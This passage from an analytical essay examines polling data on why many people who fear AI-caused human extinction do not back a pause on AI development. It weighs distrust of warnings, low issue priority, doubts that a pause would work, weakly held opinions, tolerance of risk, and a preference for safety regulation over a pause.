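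People can also distrust the warnings. About half of Americans thought company leaders sincerely believed their warnings that AI could destroy humanity, while 26% called the warnings marketing. The French figures for warnings from AI company employees were almost the same, and 34.2% of French people aged 25 to 34 suspected marketing. People who see the warnings as marketing will mostly report less fear, so their distrust doesn't explain why people who fear catastrophe might not back a pause. But a person could also believe in the danger and distrust the proposed remedy. The French AI company Mistral has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition, and a voter who agrees might see a pause as a way to protect the leading companies.

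### A real fear with a low rank

The best poll comparing voters' fear of AI with the priority they give it comes from *The Argument*, an American magazine, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought AI would probably cause human extinction and did not list it.

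That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction from AI and listed AI as a top issue, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. About 5% of everyone else (4 in 73) listed AI. Rounding makes both figures uncertain, but people who think AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

A person can care a great deal about an issue and still rank it below the cost of living and healthcare, so a low ranking for AI doesn't show that people are indifferent to it. When Blue Rose Research (2026) asked Americans about 39 issues in January, AI came 29th, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Coleman and colleagues found that Americans ranked preventing extinction from any cause sixth of eight goals. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine ways humanity might end, and AI came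 fifth by the share who were at least somewhat concerned.

Campaigners have run into the same problem. A 2025 test of messages about AI on 1,063 respondents found that existential risk was the weakest theme. Jobs seem easier to campaign on, since people can picture losing one. In the Los Angeles Times article, a Minnesota truck driver names job losses as his main worry and describes self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day. He mentions the film *Terminator* when talking about the danger of machines killing everyone, and says he doesn't know where AI will end up and can't control it.

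However, when people in the same poll rated each goal separately, they were about as likely to want the government to prioritise human control of AI as to want it to protect workers. So messages about existential risk seem to grip people less than messages about jobs, even though the two goals get similar support.

Low priority is a good explanation for why people who fear AI catastrophe don't vote or campaign on it, but it doesn't explain well why they would choose "continue" over "pause" in a survey, since both answers take the same effort. Priority would start to matter if the question included a downside of pausing. For example, a worried voter who ranks healthcare first may well refuse a pause that would delay new medicines.

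### Expecting it to fail

People might think a pause is a good idea but not bother to support it because they expect companies to build the systems anyway. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned from Bryson Gillette, a majority of American adults expected companies to develop superhuman AI, and half thought that AI as capable as a human expert would arrive with minimal safeguards. Yet just under two thirds supported an immediate pause.

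If more than 50% of adults expected superhuman AI and about 64% backed a pause, at least 14% did both, so expecting superhuman AI did not stop them from supporting a pause. The totals can't show whether people who expected superhuman AI were less likely than others to support one. Expecting superhuman AI is also not quite the same as expecting a pause to fail. A person can expect it because she doubts that any government will try to stop it, and still think a pause would succeed if a government tried.

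### How firmly people hold these views

Some of the gap may come from people who gave two quick answers and never compared them. The share who fear catastrophe changes with the wording. In one poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, while in another, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely. The questions were asked months apart and measure different things, but they suggest that many people have a vague unease, which they may or may not report as fear depending on the answers offered. The 22% who had no view on the pause are also consistent with this explanation. Rethink Priorities warned about such "pseudo-opinions" in 2023.

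However, one fairly hard test suggests that the concern was not purely a product of the questionnaire. After its first poll on AI and extinction in 2023, YouGov worried that earlier questions about a pause had primed people, and that its wording made them take for granted that AI could end humanity. It changed both in a second poll, and the results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

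Another approach is to test whether arguments change people's minds. In March 2026 the audience of the Harvard event was asked, before and after it, how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much priority the risk deserved. Asking both questions is useful because an event could raise people's estimates without raising the priority they give the subject. But the audience was small, self-selected and already very worried, so the results can't show how a voter who sees a "moderate" risk would respond. People answering just after an event may also give the answers they think its organisers want.

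Field's small experiment with a short warning passage is less exposed to that last problem, but it found no significant change. To test whether argument closes the gap, researchers would need to show a random half of a national sample the argument that AI could kill everyone, then ask both halves about the risk, its priority and a pause. If the argument raised estimates of the risk but not support for a pause, people would probably have reasons to oppose a pause other than doubting the danger.

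### Tolerating the risk or rejecting the remedy

People may tolerate more risk than they say. Someone who tells one pollster that no risk of extinction is acceptable, and another that AI carries a moderate risk but its development should continue, has in effect accepted that risk. Some people also put a lot of weight on the benefits. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits, and 35.6% agreed that not creating it would be irresponsible given those benefits.

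Scientific progress seems to be the most persuasive benefit. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested public figures' statements about AI on American voters. Respondents preferred calls for careful stewardship, and even condemnations of AI, to lavish praise. The most popular positive statement was Sam Altman's about the gains from faster scientific progress, which 38% agreed with and 18% disagreed with. Someone who agrees with that statement could knowingly accept a moderate risk of catastrophe for those gains.

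The other explanation is that people find the risk unacceptable but want a remedy other than a pause. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports an AI Policy Institute poll from January 2025 in which 73% of Americans backed mandatory safety measures and approval by a government board before release. When the only options were a ban on more powerful systems or no regulation, 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation. By June 2026 the share choosing the ban had risen to 63%, so fear of unregulated AI seems to have grown a lot.

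Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, described the same pattern in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* in 2024. He thought voters didn't see stopping AI as an option, considered an unrestricted industry risky, and wanted a third way. He campaigns for caution, and the institute wrote the questions that offered the third way. But results from Quinnipiac, a pollster with no such cause, also support his view. At least 81% of the people concerned about human survival supported safety standards even if they slowed development, so at most 19% of them can be content to leave AI as it is.

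I think the second reading fits most of the evidence better, but both could be true. A voter who backs safety standards instead of a pause accepts whatever risk she thinks would remain under those standards, which could be tiny or quite large.

Asking worried people who choose "continue" two follow-up questions would mostly separate the readings. The first is whether they would back a pause that every country joined and inspectors could verify. The second is whether they would still continue if independent experts agreed on a 5% chance of extinction and no such pause were possible. Suppose that of 100 such people, 60 would back the verified pause and 15 of the remaining 40 would continue despite the 5% chance. The 60 objected to the pause they were first offered, and only the 15 have shown a tolerance of at least 5%. The other 25 would no longer choose to continue at 5%, so they probably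 had a smaller number in mind when they called the risk "moderate".
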